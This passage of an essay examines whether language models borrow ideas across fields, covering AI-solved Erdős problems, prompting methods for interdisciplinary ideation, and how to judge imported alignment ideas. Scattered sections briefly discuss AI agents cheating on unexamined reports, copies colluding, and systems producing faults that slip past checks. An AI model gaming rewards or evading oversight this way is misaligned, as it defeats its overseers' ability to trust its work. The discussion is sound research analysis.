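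Anthropic staff gave the problem to Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how separate copies worked on it alone, then one copy summarised their ideas for a further round of copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, and the resulting proof is simpler but gives a weaker bound. Like OpenAI's proof, it uses number fields, in this case fields made by adding many square roots. Two companies' models therefore drew on the same area of mathematics, which suggests that the problem itself leads there once somebody seriously looks for a counterexample. Anthropic's staff also knew by then that a counterexample existed, which made the attempt much more likely to succeed.

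A prompt can also help a model without indicating where to look. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than 50 years, with a prompt that encouraged it not to give up. Similar encouragement might make a model more likely to draw on other fields unasked, because a model that stops early will mostly have tried familiar approaches. The proof itself is not evidence of transfer between fields.

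### Primitive sets and random paths

A few weeks before the unit distance result, a model solved Erdős problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. To measure the size of such a set, Erdős added up 1/(a log a) over its members a. He and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the members are very large, the total can exceed 1 only very slightly. Jared Lichtman had proved the best previous limit, about 1.399.

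Liam Price, an amateur, put the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. He probably gave it little more than the problem itself, since Physics World classes the case as directly prompting a language model and Tao calls it "an autonomous AI query". Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, turned the output into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

The method uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. It starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by a prime, or a power of a prime, chosen at random. From 12, it can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of log 2/log 12, log 3/log 12 and log 2/log 12. These add up to 1 because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Every number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can include at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore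 add up to at most 1. With a suitable choice of starting points, the chance of visiting a large number a is roughly 1/(a log a), which gives the conjectured limit.

According to heise online's *Creative solution*, Tao said the result more closely connects the "anatomy of integers", meaning the way numbers break into factors, with the theory of Markov processes. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics, which nobody had thought to apply here. Alexeev and colleagues have since used the method to settle a second conjecture from 1966 and to shorten the proof of a third result.

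The two fields in this example also look less distant on closer inspection. In his blog post on *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao observes that much of the earlier work had implicitly used a Markov chain that always divides by the largest prime factor. The new chain's weights come from a function that every analytic number theorist knows. It is unclear how much of the link to probability was in the model's proof. Heise online credits the model with proposing Markov chains, while Alexeev and colleagues say only that its output suggested the method. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. A model may thus use an idea from another field without identifying it, and the idea will be lost unless a reader recognises it.

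### Withholding what came later

In most tests of originality, the model may have read the answer. These open problems avoid that difficulty, and so does keeping the answer out of the training text. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

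The example suits this subject because Einstein needed an idea from another field. By 1911 he had special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers had also measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, so a model could check its theory against a known number. Einstein still lacked the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed over the previous decades. He began learning it in 1912 with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. To pass the test, a model would have to make that connection without Grossmann's help.

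Success would be very strong evidence, but failure would be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might fail because it was weak in general. Modern knowledge could also leak in through post-training, or through a prompt written by someone who knows which facts will matter.

For alignment, a developer could withhold a subject from the training data instead of a time period. It would pretrain two models on the same text, but leave out alignment papers, forum posts and discussions of AI risk for one of them. Researchers would then describe alignment problems to both models in ordinary words, perhaps asking how to reward a system when they can measure only part of what they want.

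If the model trained without alignment writing proposed the economists' multitask model, that would be real transfer, because it could not be repeating an alignment paper. Researchers could check its other proposals against ideas that people have already brought into alignment, such as incomplete preferences and common-cause failures. If the model trained on the alignment literature drew on fewer source fields, that would be evidence that the literature keeps models to familiar ideas. No experiment described so far separates this effect from the general narrowing that happens in post-training.

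The filter would be difficult to get right. News, fiction and ordinary machine learning papers all discuss alignment, but if the developer removes too much, the model won't know enough about AI to understand the problems. The answer key also contains only ideas that somebody has already imported, so the test would measure whether a model can find ideas of that kind, not whether any remain to be found.

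A cheaper version would use older models. Dung and Mai published their comparison of shared failures among alignment techniques in 2025. A researcher could take a model whose training ended before then, describe a plan with several layers of safeguards, and check whether its response mentions that the safeguards might all fail together. One test would prove little, but a few dozen, each based on an idea imported from another field at a known date, would give a rough success rate, which researchers could measure at each degree of prompting.

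### What mathematics has that alignment lacks

The unit distance prompt could state exactly what would count as a solution. OpenAI's automated grader judged the answer before any person looked at it, and mathematicians confirmed the proof afterwards. With a filter like that, a model can fail many times and do little harm. Wood warns that the published success leaves out the occasions when AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong, and that it will often be easier for a model to convince people than to be right. Alignment ideas are much harder to check, so a larger share of the wrong ones would go undetected.

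Mathematical ideas also need less adapting for use in another field. The model could use the theorem about towers of number fields unchanged in geometry because it is just as true there. But ideas from economics and philosophy include assumptions about people, and someone has to check whether these hold for AI systems.

A disproof is also less demanding than a safeguard, because one family of examples is enough, whereas a safeguard has to work in conditions its designers did not foresee, perhaps against a system that is looking for its weaknesses.

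Wood also points out that several ideas in the model's proof closely resemble earlier published work that its paper did not properly cite. Missing citations matter more outside mathematics, because mathematicians can still check such a proof line by line. An alignment researcher who is given an idea from insurance law without its source can't look up the conditions that lawyers attach to it, or find out whether they have since abandoned it.

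But some of the contrast with Anthropic's agents may come from how people set the tasks. The unit distance prompt ruled out partial progress, and the familiar approaches had been stuck for decades, so the model gained nothing by refining them. The alignment agents' leaderboard did reward refining familiar approaches. Researchers could remove that incentive by accepting only results above a level that no standard method has reached. They could do this today for faults with good benchmarks, such as sycophancy, but not for problems without them.

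## What changes when a model is told to look elsewhere

Tabarrok quipped that models may have made the missing connections but nobody has asked them. This suggests a position between the hopeful and the sceptical one, in which models can use what they learned about other fields but people don't ask in a way that gets them to do so. On this view, a request for ways to reduce sycophancy brings up the literature on sycophancy, and a differently worded request would bring up something else. If so, alignment researchers could solve much of the problem with little effort. But a different way of asking can mean anything from one extra sentence to a five-stage procedure, and the results vary accordingly.

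### One extra sentence

Vague encouragement does little to make a model's ideas more varied and can make them more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4o to make each of 100 product ideas bolder, then repeated the instruction, and the ideas became much more alike. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts for creativity made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still resembled each other.

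*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) compared three ways of prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to solve open problems in biomedicine. The first asked for a solution. The second told the model to choose other fields and find a solution there. In the third, the model listed the things in the problem and the relations between them, then described a problem in another field with the same relations, and only then looked for a solution.

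For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug is a fixed source leaking a substance that spreads through uneven surroundings and gradually drains away. The same description fits a leaking underground storage tank. Based on that analogy, the model proposed using hydrologists' software for predicting how pollution moves through groundwater.

| | Problem only | Told to use other fields | Analogy first |
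|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of fields in 150 answers | 2.6 | 2.8 | about 5.7 |
| Effective number of solutions in 150 answers | 5.8 | 8.3 | about 16 |
| Solutions judged novel, depending on the model | 2% to 9% | 22% to 38% | 50% to 69% |

The effective numbers count near-duplicates as one. The plain instruction made solutions more novel but hardly widened the range of fields they came from. Listing the relations first roughly doubled that range.

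An AI judge scored novelty here, but people mostly agreed with it. When they compared a solution based on an analogy with one from the plain instruction, they called the analogy-based one more novel 78% of the time. They considered the analogy-based solutions reasonable approaches 67% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also picked one promising solution for each of four problems and had a coding agent implement it. One solution came from chess programs, which use tables to value a piece differently depending on its square. The researchers applied such tables to short strands of genetic material, where a pattern's effect depends on its position. With the tables, a simple model predicted the strands' properties better on five of six datasets under one way of dividing the data, and on all six under another. The four successes can't be used to estimate how often such ideas work, because the researchers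 chose which ones to build.

### Idea-Catalyst, step by step

Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, turned the instruction into a longer procedure called Idea-Catalyst. The user supplies a sentence or two about a research problem and names the target field. A language model then does the rest:

1. **Split the problem.** The model breaks the problem into research questions and searches the target field's papers on each. It judges whether researchers have largely answered the question, partly answered it or barely explored it, and lists the difficulties that remain.
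2. **Restate it without jargon.** The model writes a second version of each question and difficulty in general terms. A question about when an AI system should take the initiative and when it should defer to its user becomes "When should control be exercised versus withheld?"
3. **Search other fields.** For each unsolved item, the model chooses fields that may have faced the same difficulty, leaving out close neighbours. It writes search queries in each field's own vocabulary, and drops a field if most of the papers it finds there are irrelevant.
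4. **Translate back.** The model combines what it found with existing methods in the target field to make a short sketch of an idea.
5. **Rank.** The model compares the sketches two at a time and puts those with the most potential first.

Holyoak and Koh's account of memory suggests why restating the problem without jargon might help. Jargon mostly brings up the problem's own literature, and removing it makes more distant ideas more likely to come up. The search queries instead supply the surface features of the source field. Splitting the problem focuses the search on where the target field has stalled, so the model spends less effort on questions researchers have already answered well.

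Kargupta and colleagues tested the procedure on 400 published papers that had borrowed an idea from another field. The model saw each paper's problem but not its solution, and could search only papers from earlier years. A larger AI model then compared the result with the published idea.

The researchers also tried two simpler prompts. The plain prompt asked the model to identify useful source fields, search them and propose ideas. The guided prompt had the model read papers from the target field first and then choose source fields some distance from it. The last row of the table covers each method's top three ideas, and the other rows cover only its top-ranked idea.

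| | Plain | Guided | Idea-Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human idea for novelty | 14% | 68% | 83% |
| Preferred for usefulness | 36% | 70% | 66% |
| Preferred overall | 31% | 72% | 71% |
| Spread over source fields | 0.326 | 0.812 | 0.682 |

The spread is a normalised entropy, the Shannon entropy divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 if the ideas draw equally on every field and 0 if they all draw on one.

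With the plain prompt, the model chose computer science as the source field for 947 of its 1,200 top ideas (three for each of 400 problems). Many of the problems came from computer science, so the model had mostly named the field it started in.

The guided prompt produced most of the improvement without Idea-Catalyst's special steps, raising the novelty figure from 14% to 68%. Its top idea also did slightly better than Idea-Catalyst's on usefulness and overall. Idea-Catalyst led overall only when the judge considered the top two or three ideas. Its often-quoted 21% gain in novelty is relative to the guided prompt. A researcher with little time could therefore try two rules, reading the target field's papers first and excluding neighbouring fields, though the experiment does not show which matters more.

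The guided prompt drew on a wider range of fields than Idea-Catalyst did, but it also chose computer science or engineering more often (about 20% of its choices, compared with 11%), so a wider range was not better in itself.

None of the tests removed the restating step alone, so the evidence for it is indirect. When the researchers removed the steps that split the problem and search the target field's papers, the overall figure fell from 71% to 64%, but novelty barely changed.

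The model was also small, with 14 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off its written reasoning to save time. A much stronger model might need the procedure less or get more out of it.

The AI judge is a more serious problem. For rating borrowed insights, it was told that non-obvious perspectives typically come from fields far from the target, so it had a reason to mark down anything from computer science, regardless of merit. Six PhD researchers who tried Idea-Catalyst on their own problems were more restrained than the judge. On average, they rated its ideas 3.2 out of 5 for novelty and 3.0 for usefulness, and they found them wordy.

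Developers can also train a model to follow such a procedure, so users don't have to ask for it. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. One looks for a weakness shared by existing methods, another for a mechanism that overcame a similar difficulty elsewhere, and a third writes the proposal. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model for these roles on machine learning papers from 2026. On their overall score, it beat agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 by 5.9% and those running on GPT-5.4 by 5.1%.

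However, the judge was the same 27-billion-parameter model that the winning system was built on, and AI judges can be biased towards their own output. The training reward is also an odd choice for finding missed ideas, because a proposal scored higher if it resembled what researchers had gone on to publish and cited the same papers. This trains a model to anticipate where a field is going, which is useful, but it gives little reward for an idea the field would never have reached.

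### An alignment question, restated

The following example shows how the procedure might work on an alignment problem. It is an illustration, not the result of an experiment.

Suppose a developer asks how to reward an automated alignment researcher for work its supervisor cannot check. Without the jargon, the question is how people pay for work whose quality they cannot observe.

"Cannot check" covers several situations. The supervisor may be able to check at great expense, may find out later, or may never find out. Economists call work of the last kind a credence good, meaning one that the buyer can't evaluate even after receiving it. For example, a car owner may never learn whether the old gearbox needed replacing.

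A search of economics, construction, medicine and accounting might turn up these arrangements:

| What people do | What it relies on | Alignment version | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client keeps back part of a builder's fee until defects have had time to appear | Faults show up eventually, and the builder still wants the money | Hold back part of the reward until later experiments have tested the result | Some faults never show up, and training may end before others do |
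| A doctor prescribes a drug but does not sell it | She gains nothing from a needless prescription | One model decides what work is needed and another does it, with separate rewards | Copies of one model may share mistakes, or collude |
| An auditor examines a small sample of transactions in depth | A close examination reveals fraud, and the penalty is large | Experts spend days on a few randomly chosen reports | Even the experts may not recognise bad work |

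Translating an idea from another field back to alignment requires checking the details. Suppose a model gains one unit of reward by cheating on a report nobody examines, and experts examine 1% of reports. The penalty for getting caught must then exceed 99 units for cheating to lower the model's average reward, since 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. Penalties that large and rare would probably make training erratic. If the experts could examine 10% of reports, any penalty above 9 units would be enough.

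The ranking depends on which version of the problem the developer has. When other people will test the research's predictions within weeks, holding back part of the reward looks best, because the supervisor only has to wait. If nobody will ever find out whether the research was right, neither waiting nor sampling helps. Separating the two roles might still help, because it removes a reason to cheat and doesn't depend on catching anyone. Alignment researchers already use versions of some of these arrangements, so the example does not show that they missed anything.

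The wording of the restatement affects which field the model turns to. The word "pay" leads to economics. If the question were instead how one party can get good work from another when it can't tell good work from bad, it could also lead to biology. Soybeans house bacteria in their roots in return for nitrogen, and they reduce the oxygen supply to the parts of the root where the bacteria provide too little. This resembles rewarding an AI system for good work, but it doesn't solve the supervisor's problem, because the plant can respond to how much nitrogen it gets and the supervisor has no equivalent signal.

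In Idea-Catalyst, the model writes the restatement, so a user can run the procedure without knowing where the answer lies. A researcher who writes the restatement herself and uses the word "pay" has nearly named the field, and has given the model more help than she may realise.

### Supplying the source

Researchers can also give the model a source, even a randomly chosen one. In the product-design experiment by Liu and colleagues, the source for a new car feature might be a pickle.

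Random sources raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5, but the seven models as a group did not gain. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two highest-rated models, the gain was 0.02 across all pairings (indistinguishable from zero), 0.12 for the more distant half, and 0.24 for the most distant tenth. For the models as a group, a source close to the product was slightly worse than no source. The researchers looked at several cut-offs for distance, and the gains were barely statistically significant, so the upward trend is more reliable than any one figure.

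Models may already reach moderately distant ideas without help, which would explain why a nearby source adds nothing. If that were the only reason, the models with the widest knowledge would gain least from a hint, but the two best models gained most. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may also be better at using a remote idea once they have it.

For alignment, this suggests that hints from close fields are wasted. Anthropic's agents already used ideas from statistics and information theory without prompting, so a researcher who suggests a field should probably choose a much more distant one. Gwern's loop, which draws pairs of concepts at random, might also do better if it skipped pairs that are closely related.

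The wording of a prompt also affects what a model borrows. In a preliminary test, the researchers told models to respond as an artist who attends to appearances, and they began proposing pickle-green cars. When told to respond as a lazy person, the models gave shorter answers but still mostly borrowed functions, such as a coating that seals scratches.

Raters generally judged the more original ideas to be less feasible (correlation −0.74). The raters were members of the public assessing consumer products, for which almost any feature counts as an answer. An alignment proposal has to solve a particular problem, so a random source is much more likely to be useless.

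This raises the question of whether models benefit from a well-chosen source or merely from having something different to work with. Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, tested this with GPT-5 on 30 machine learning problems. They restated each problem in the vocabulary of several subfields and used each version to find methods for the model to draw on. An AI judge compared the resulting proposals for novelty with proposals made in other ways:

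| Compared with | Proposals with matched methods from several subfields won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| No methods supplied | 60% | 40% |
| Methods from the problem's own subfield | 67% | 30% |
| Randomly chosen methods | 47% | 53% |

With so few problems, chance could explain any of these differences. Still, careful matching gave no visible advantage over random choice. The matched methods did fit together a little better. GPT-5 listed a source it had not really used in 8 of the 30 proposals with random methods, compared with 1 of the 30 with matched methods.

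If this result holds up, it weakens the case for elaborate search procedures, since randomly chosen papers would work as well. But the test covered only subfields of machine learning, such as vision and robotics, whose methods are often interchangeable. It also measured novelty. A randomly chosen method can make a proposal novel, but the proposal is likely to fail if the method does not fit the problem.

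Giving a model papers to read can narrow its ideas as well as widen them. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics from ten models. When a model got the same eight papers each time, its ideas were 6% to 18% less varied than with no papers. When the papers changed between attempts, four of the five ways of choosing them made the ideas 10% to 18% more varied. In 79% of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the proposal.

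This evidence suggests that sharing one literature survey made the proposals from Anthropic's August agents more alike, and that giving each agent a different survey might have made them more varied. But the benefit to variety may be fading. Across four families of models, supplying papers slightly increased the variety of ideas from the 2025 versions and slightly reduced it for the 2026 versions, mainly because the newer models' ideas were more varied without papers. Papers helped the quality of ideas more in the 2026 versions than in the 2025 versions.

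### Searching outside the model

A more radical approach takes the choice of ideas away from the language model. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alien Space of Science* that a good unexpected idea must have coherence, meaning its parts fit together, and low availability, meaning current researchers are unlikely to think of it. They built a separate program to score each property.

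The researchers began with 16,068 papers on language models. A language model broke each paper into short statements about its methods, and the researchers grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A typical paper contains three or four atoms.

The coherence score, C, comes from a small neural network trained to predict which atoms appear together in a paper. C is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the network gives a combination's atoms. The availability score comes from another network, trained to match part of a researcher's past work with the rest of it. This network can estimate how close any combination is to a given researcher's work. The availability score is the median of these estimates for the few closest researchers, so a single prolific generalist can't make an idea count as available.

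The program then ranks every combination by

F = (1 − β)z_C + βz_U,

where z_C and z_U measure how far the combination's coherence and unavailability lie above average, in standard deviations, and β sets the balance between them. The researchers used β = 0.7. A conventional combination with z_C = 2.5 and z_U = −1 scores only 0.05. One that is less obviously coherent but much less available, with z_C = 1 and z_U = 2, scores 1.7.

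The program scored all 3,353,896 sets of three atoms in under 15 minutes and kept the best 300. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked for novel but feasible combinations. Claude then wrote up the combinations from every method as short proposals.

| Who chose the combinations | Effective number of distinct ideas in 300 | Average human rating |
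|---|---|---|
| The scoring program | 225 | 4.03 |
| Claude, all in one list | 198 | not rated |
| Claude, in 300 separate requests | 57 | 4.03 |
| Gemini, all in one list | 183 | not rated |
| Gemini, in 300 separate requests | 97 | 3.68 |
| Chance | 250 | 3.75 |

How the researchers asked mattered more than which method they used. Claude's ideas were more than three times as varied when it wrote them in one list, where it could see what it had already proposed. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also reports that GPT-4o's product ideas were much less varied when each came from a separate session. Anyone who plans to run a thousand copies of a model on a problem should therefore let them see each other's proposals and tell them to avoid repeats.

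The human ratings cover only ten ideas per method. Random combinations scored higher than Gemini's, perhaps because Claude can write a plausible-sounding plan around almost any three ingredients. The difference was clearer when an automated system developed the same ideas, ran short experiments and wrote reports. An AI judge ranked the scoring program's reports best on average, just ahead of Claude's and well ahead of those based on random combinations.

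The reports also drifted from their starting ideas, as in Anthropic's experiments, where different starting points soon stopped mattering. Only two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability at the start, but eight of its ten reports did. None of the scoring program's ideas drifted toward interpretability. An unusual enough starting point may therefore prevent drift toward familiar topics, though ten ideas are too few to be sure.

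Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict later research. They rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 combinations. Of these combinations, 2,424 appeared in papers in 2025. The 10,000 combinations with the highest coherence included 762 of those, 35.9 times the roughly 21 expected by chance.

That figure is weak evidence about missed ideas, because it comes from the coherence score alone and all but 29 of the 762 combinations had already appeared in an earlier paper. For new combinations, the coherence score did 2.35 times as well as chance. Giving availability a weight of 0.4 raised this to 3.24 times, or 40 combinations among the 10,000. With a weight of 0.9, the list contained none of the combinations from 2025. A good idea that researchers are very unlikely to think of will usually take longer than a year to appear,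 so the method can't score well on this test by finding the ideas it is meant to find.

All the atoms come from papers on language models. The method can find unusual combinations within that research, but it can't draw on inspection games unless a language-model paper has already used them.

Adding atoms from economics or biology would not be enough. The coherence score depends on what has appeared together in papers, so it would probably be low for a combination from two separate literatures. Swanson's pairing of fish oil with Raynaud's disease might well have failed such a test. A search for ideas from other fields would need another way to judge fit, perhaps by comparing relations as Shen and colleagues did.

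A combination can also have low availability either because researchers never thought of it or because they avoided it as dangerous or unworkable. The score can't distinguish these cases, and Artiles and colleagues warn that in fields with harmful uses, their method could bring up ideas that people have left alone for good reason.

### Earlier models with two papers in hand

Older models struggled to judge whether two papers were worth combining, even when researchers chose both for them. For *IDRBench*, a benchmark first posted in 2025, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of papers from different fields and asked whether combining them would make promising research. Some pairs came from real interdisciplinary papers, and about ten times as many were random. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted nearly all the real pairs but also more than half of the random ones, so only about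 one in seven of the pairs it accepted was real. Human experts still rated its descriptions of the combined ideas as mostly correct and clear. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the benchmark results are now mainly a record of what early models could do.

### How much help each result involves

None of these experiments provides much support for unprompted transfer. When Shen and colleagues gave models only the problem, at most 9% of the solutions were novel.

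The best evidence for the middle position comes from prompts that tell a model to look outside the field without saying where. This instruction has a weak effect on its own, but works much better if the prompt also excludes neighbouring fields or makes the model set out the problem's relations first. Idea-Catalyst also fits this category, because its user names only the target field. All the figures come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and they mostly measure the novelty and variety of ideas, not whether the ideas are good.

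The experiments with random products, supplied papers and pairs of papers all gave the model its source, so they tested how well models apply an idea. The work of Artiles and colleagues did too, but a program chose what to give the model. This suggests that software can do some of the noticing, at least within one field.

Naming a field is the kind of help that has been directly tested the least. Choi and Song came closest, but their fields were all branches of machine learning. Yet it is the easiest kind to automate, because a program can go through every field in turn, much as in Hanson's plan. The database that Idea-Catalyst searches divides research into 23 broad fields. Pairing each of 100 alignment problems with every field except computer science would take 2,200 requests. Shen and colleagues put the cost of their analogy method at about two cents per problem, so the whole search might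 cost less than $50. Somebody would then have to decide which of the 2,200 proposals to test.

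## Whether an imported idea can be judged

A researcher who has to choose among the 2,200 proposals, 100 from each of 22 outside fields, may doubt that alignment was ever short of ideas. Researchers may already have more suggestions than they can try, and lack a way to tell which ones deserve months of work. If so, thousands of new proposals would make matters worse, because somebody has to read the weak ones too.

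How serious this is depends on how well experts can judge an idea that nobody has tried.

### The same ideas before and after the work

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University asked 49 experts for new ways to prompt language models, and had an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic with the help of retrieved papers, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the agent, rated its ideas on average as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work than the human experts' ideas.

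In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without knowing whether it came from a person (19 ideas) or the agent (24). They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing who or what had produced each idea.

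| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas finished ahead, but with so few projects that difference could be chance. In most cases, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards, which is more worrying for anyone who has to choose among proposals. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting even tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects.

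The reviewers' comments help to explain this. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once the papers were finished, reviewers could see, for example, that an AI-generated idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Six AI-generated proposals called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

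The agent's tournament may also have contributed. An agent that picks a few ideas out of thousands by how good they look will tend to pick some that look better than they are. The study did not test this explanation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and current ones may well propose better ideas. The finding about reviewers should hold up longer, because it concerns how well people can predict an experiment's result from a description. These reviewers were experts in the field of every idea they read. Someone who reviews an imported idea usually knows only one of the two fields involved, and will probably predict less accurately.

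### Ideas that experiments can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, has improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge the argument by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

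Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as normal science, and is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate such work when AI systems do it. He is less confident about conceptual research, but expects empirical research to help. Automated researchers could run a great many experiments on how to check AI systems' work, and the best methods might then help people evaluate conceptual arguments.

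Many imported ideas contain both testable and conceptual claims. One example is withholding part of a reward until the work passes later checks, as clients do with builders. A researcher can test in a day or two whether this makes a small model cheat less. No such experiment can show whether it would work on a system that understood the checks well enough to produce faults that appear only after the last one. By contrast, the comparison between evolution and training, which alignment writers have argued over for nearly twenty years, is almost entirely conceptual.

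*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts reliably agree about what counts as success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree on a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. An agent trained on people's ratings of such work learns to satisfy the raters, and the errors that remain are mostly ones that raters miss.

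An agent may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under evaluation that it is being tested for scheming.

Scientists have often shared a false belief and later corrected it. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that an aether carried light, and physicists gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't always have time to correct a shared mistake, because people may discover that a system is unsafe only after somebody has deployed it.

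This argument is itself conceptual, as Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many more errors reviewers miss in agents' work than in people's. They accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and worry mainly about the overall assessment of whether the next model is safe. An imported idea that fails to reduce sycophancy wastes a few days, but a mistaken one in a safety assessment could help justify releasing a dangerous system.

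### A comparison that reads well

Imported ideas have a weakness of their own. Suppose a model proposes a deductible for AI agents. People take less care of things they have insured, so insurers make customers pay the first part of any loss. An agent that works with a company's files loses nothing if it deletes them, so the model suggests subtracting the first part of the damage from the agent's reward. The proposal reads well and describes insurance correctly.

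A driver has something to lose before she buys insurance. The insurer takes on most of that risk, and the deductible leaves some of it with her. The agent has nothing at stake until the developer adds a penalty, so its "deductible" is just a penalty for deleting files, which any developer would have thought of. The economics of choosing the right deductible doesn't carry over either, because it involves balancing the driver's carefulness against her need for protection from a ruinous loss, and the agent has no such need.

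An insurance economist could confirm that the proposal states the theory correctly, and an alignment researcher could confirm that it describes the agent correctly, but each might assume the other had checked whether the theory applies to the agent. The same can happen with control theory. An engineer can verify that a barrier rule keeps h from falling below zero, but may not know how poorly a classifier's score tracks deception. An alignment researcher may know this but not realise how much the guarantee depends on the score being accurate.

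Extra reviewers, like extra safeguards, help only if they make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to make the same mistakes, because they share weights and training data. An imported theory is one more thing they could all get wrong.

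Suppose a developer gives an imported idea an even chance of working, and thinks a favourable report is four times as likely if the idea works than if it doesn't. Ten independent favourable reports from AI agents would raise the odds that it works to about a million to one (4¹⁰). If all ten agents learned the same mistaken version of the theory in pretraining, their reports together count as only one, and the odds are four to one. Human reviewers share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. They suggest borrowing a technique from safety cases, a network diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on each other, though it can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

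### Two hundred imports, four of them good

Suppose a model proposes 200 imported ideas, of which four are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. On average, the judge accepts 3.6 good ideas (0.9 × 4) and 19.6 bad ones (0.1 × 196), so about 16% of the accepted ideas are good.

Whether this is a poor result depends on what happens to the 23. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour for an average of 103 hours and a bonus of $600, or about $2,660 per project before computing costs. They paid reviewers $50 per review. At those rates, and assuming that carrying out an idea always reveals whether it is good, one can compare judges by what each good idea costs to find:

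| Judge | Ideas accepted | Good ones among them | Cost per good idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so researchers try everything | 200 | 4 (2%) | $133,000 |
| Accepts 60% of good ideas, 40% of bad | 81 | 2.4 (3%) | $94,000 |
| Accepts 90% of good ideas, 10% of bad | 23 | 3.6 (16%) | $20,000 |

The better judge is wrong about most of the ideas it accepts, but it still cuts the cost more than sixfold. The weaker judge saves much less and rejects 40% of the good ideas. If experts' ratings predict results as poorly as they did in the Stanford study, real judges of imported ideas may be closer to the weaker one.

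A second judge with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent. About five ideas would pass both judges, and 62% of them would be good. If both judges had learned the same false version of the source theory, and the second therefore always repeated half of the first's wrong acceptances, 14 ideas would pass and 23% would be good.

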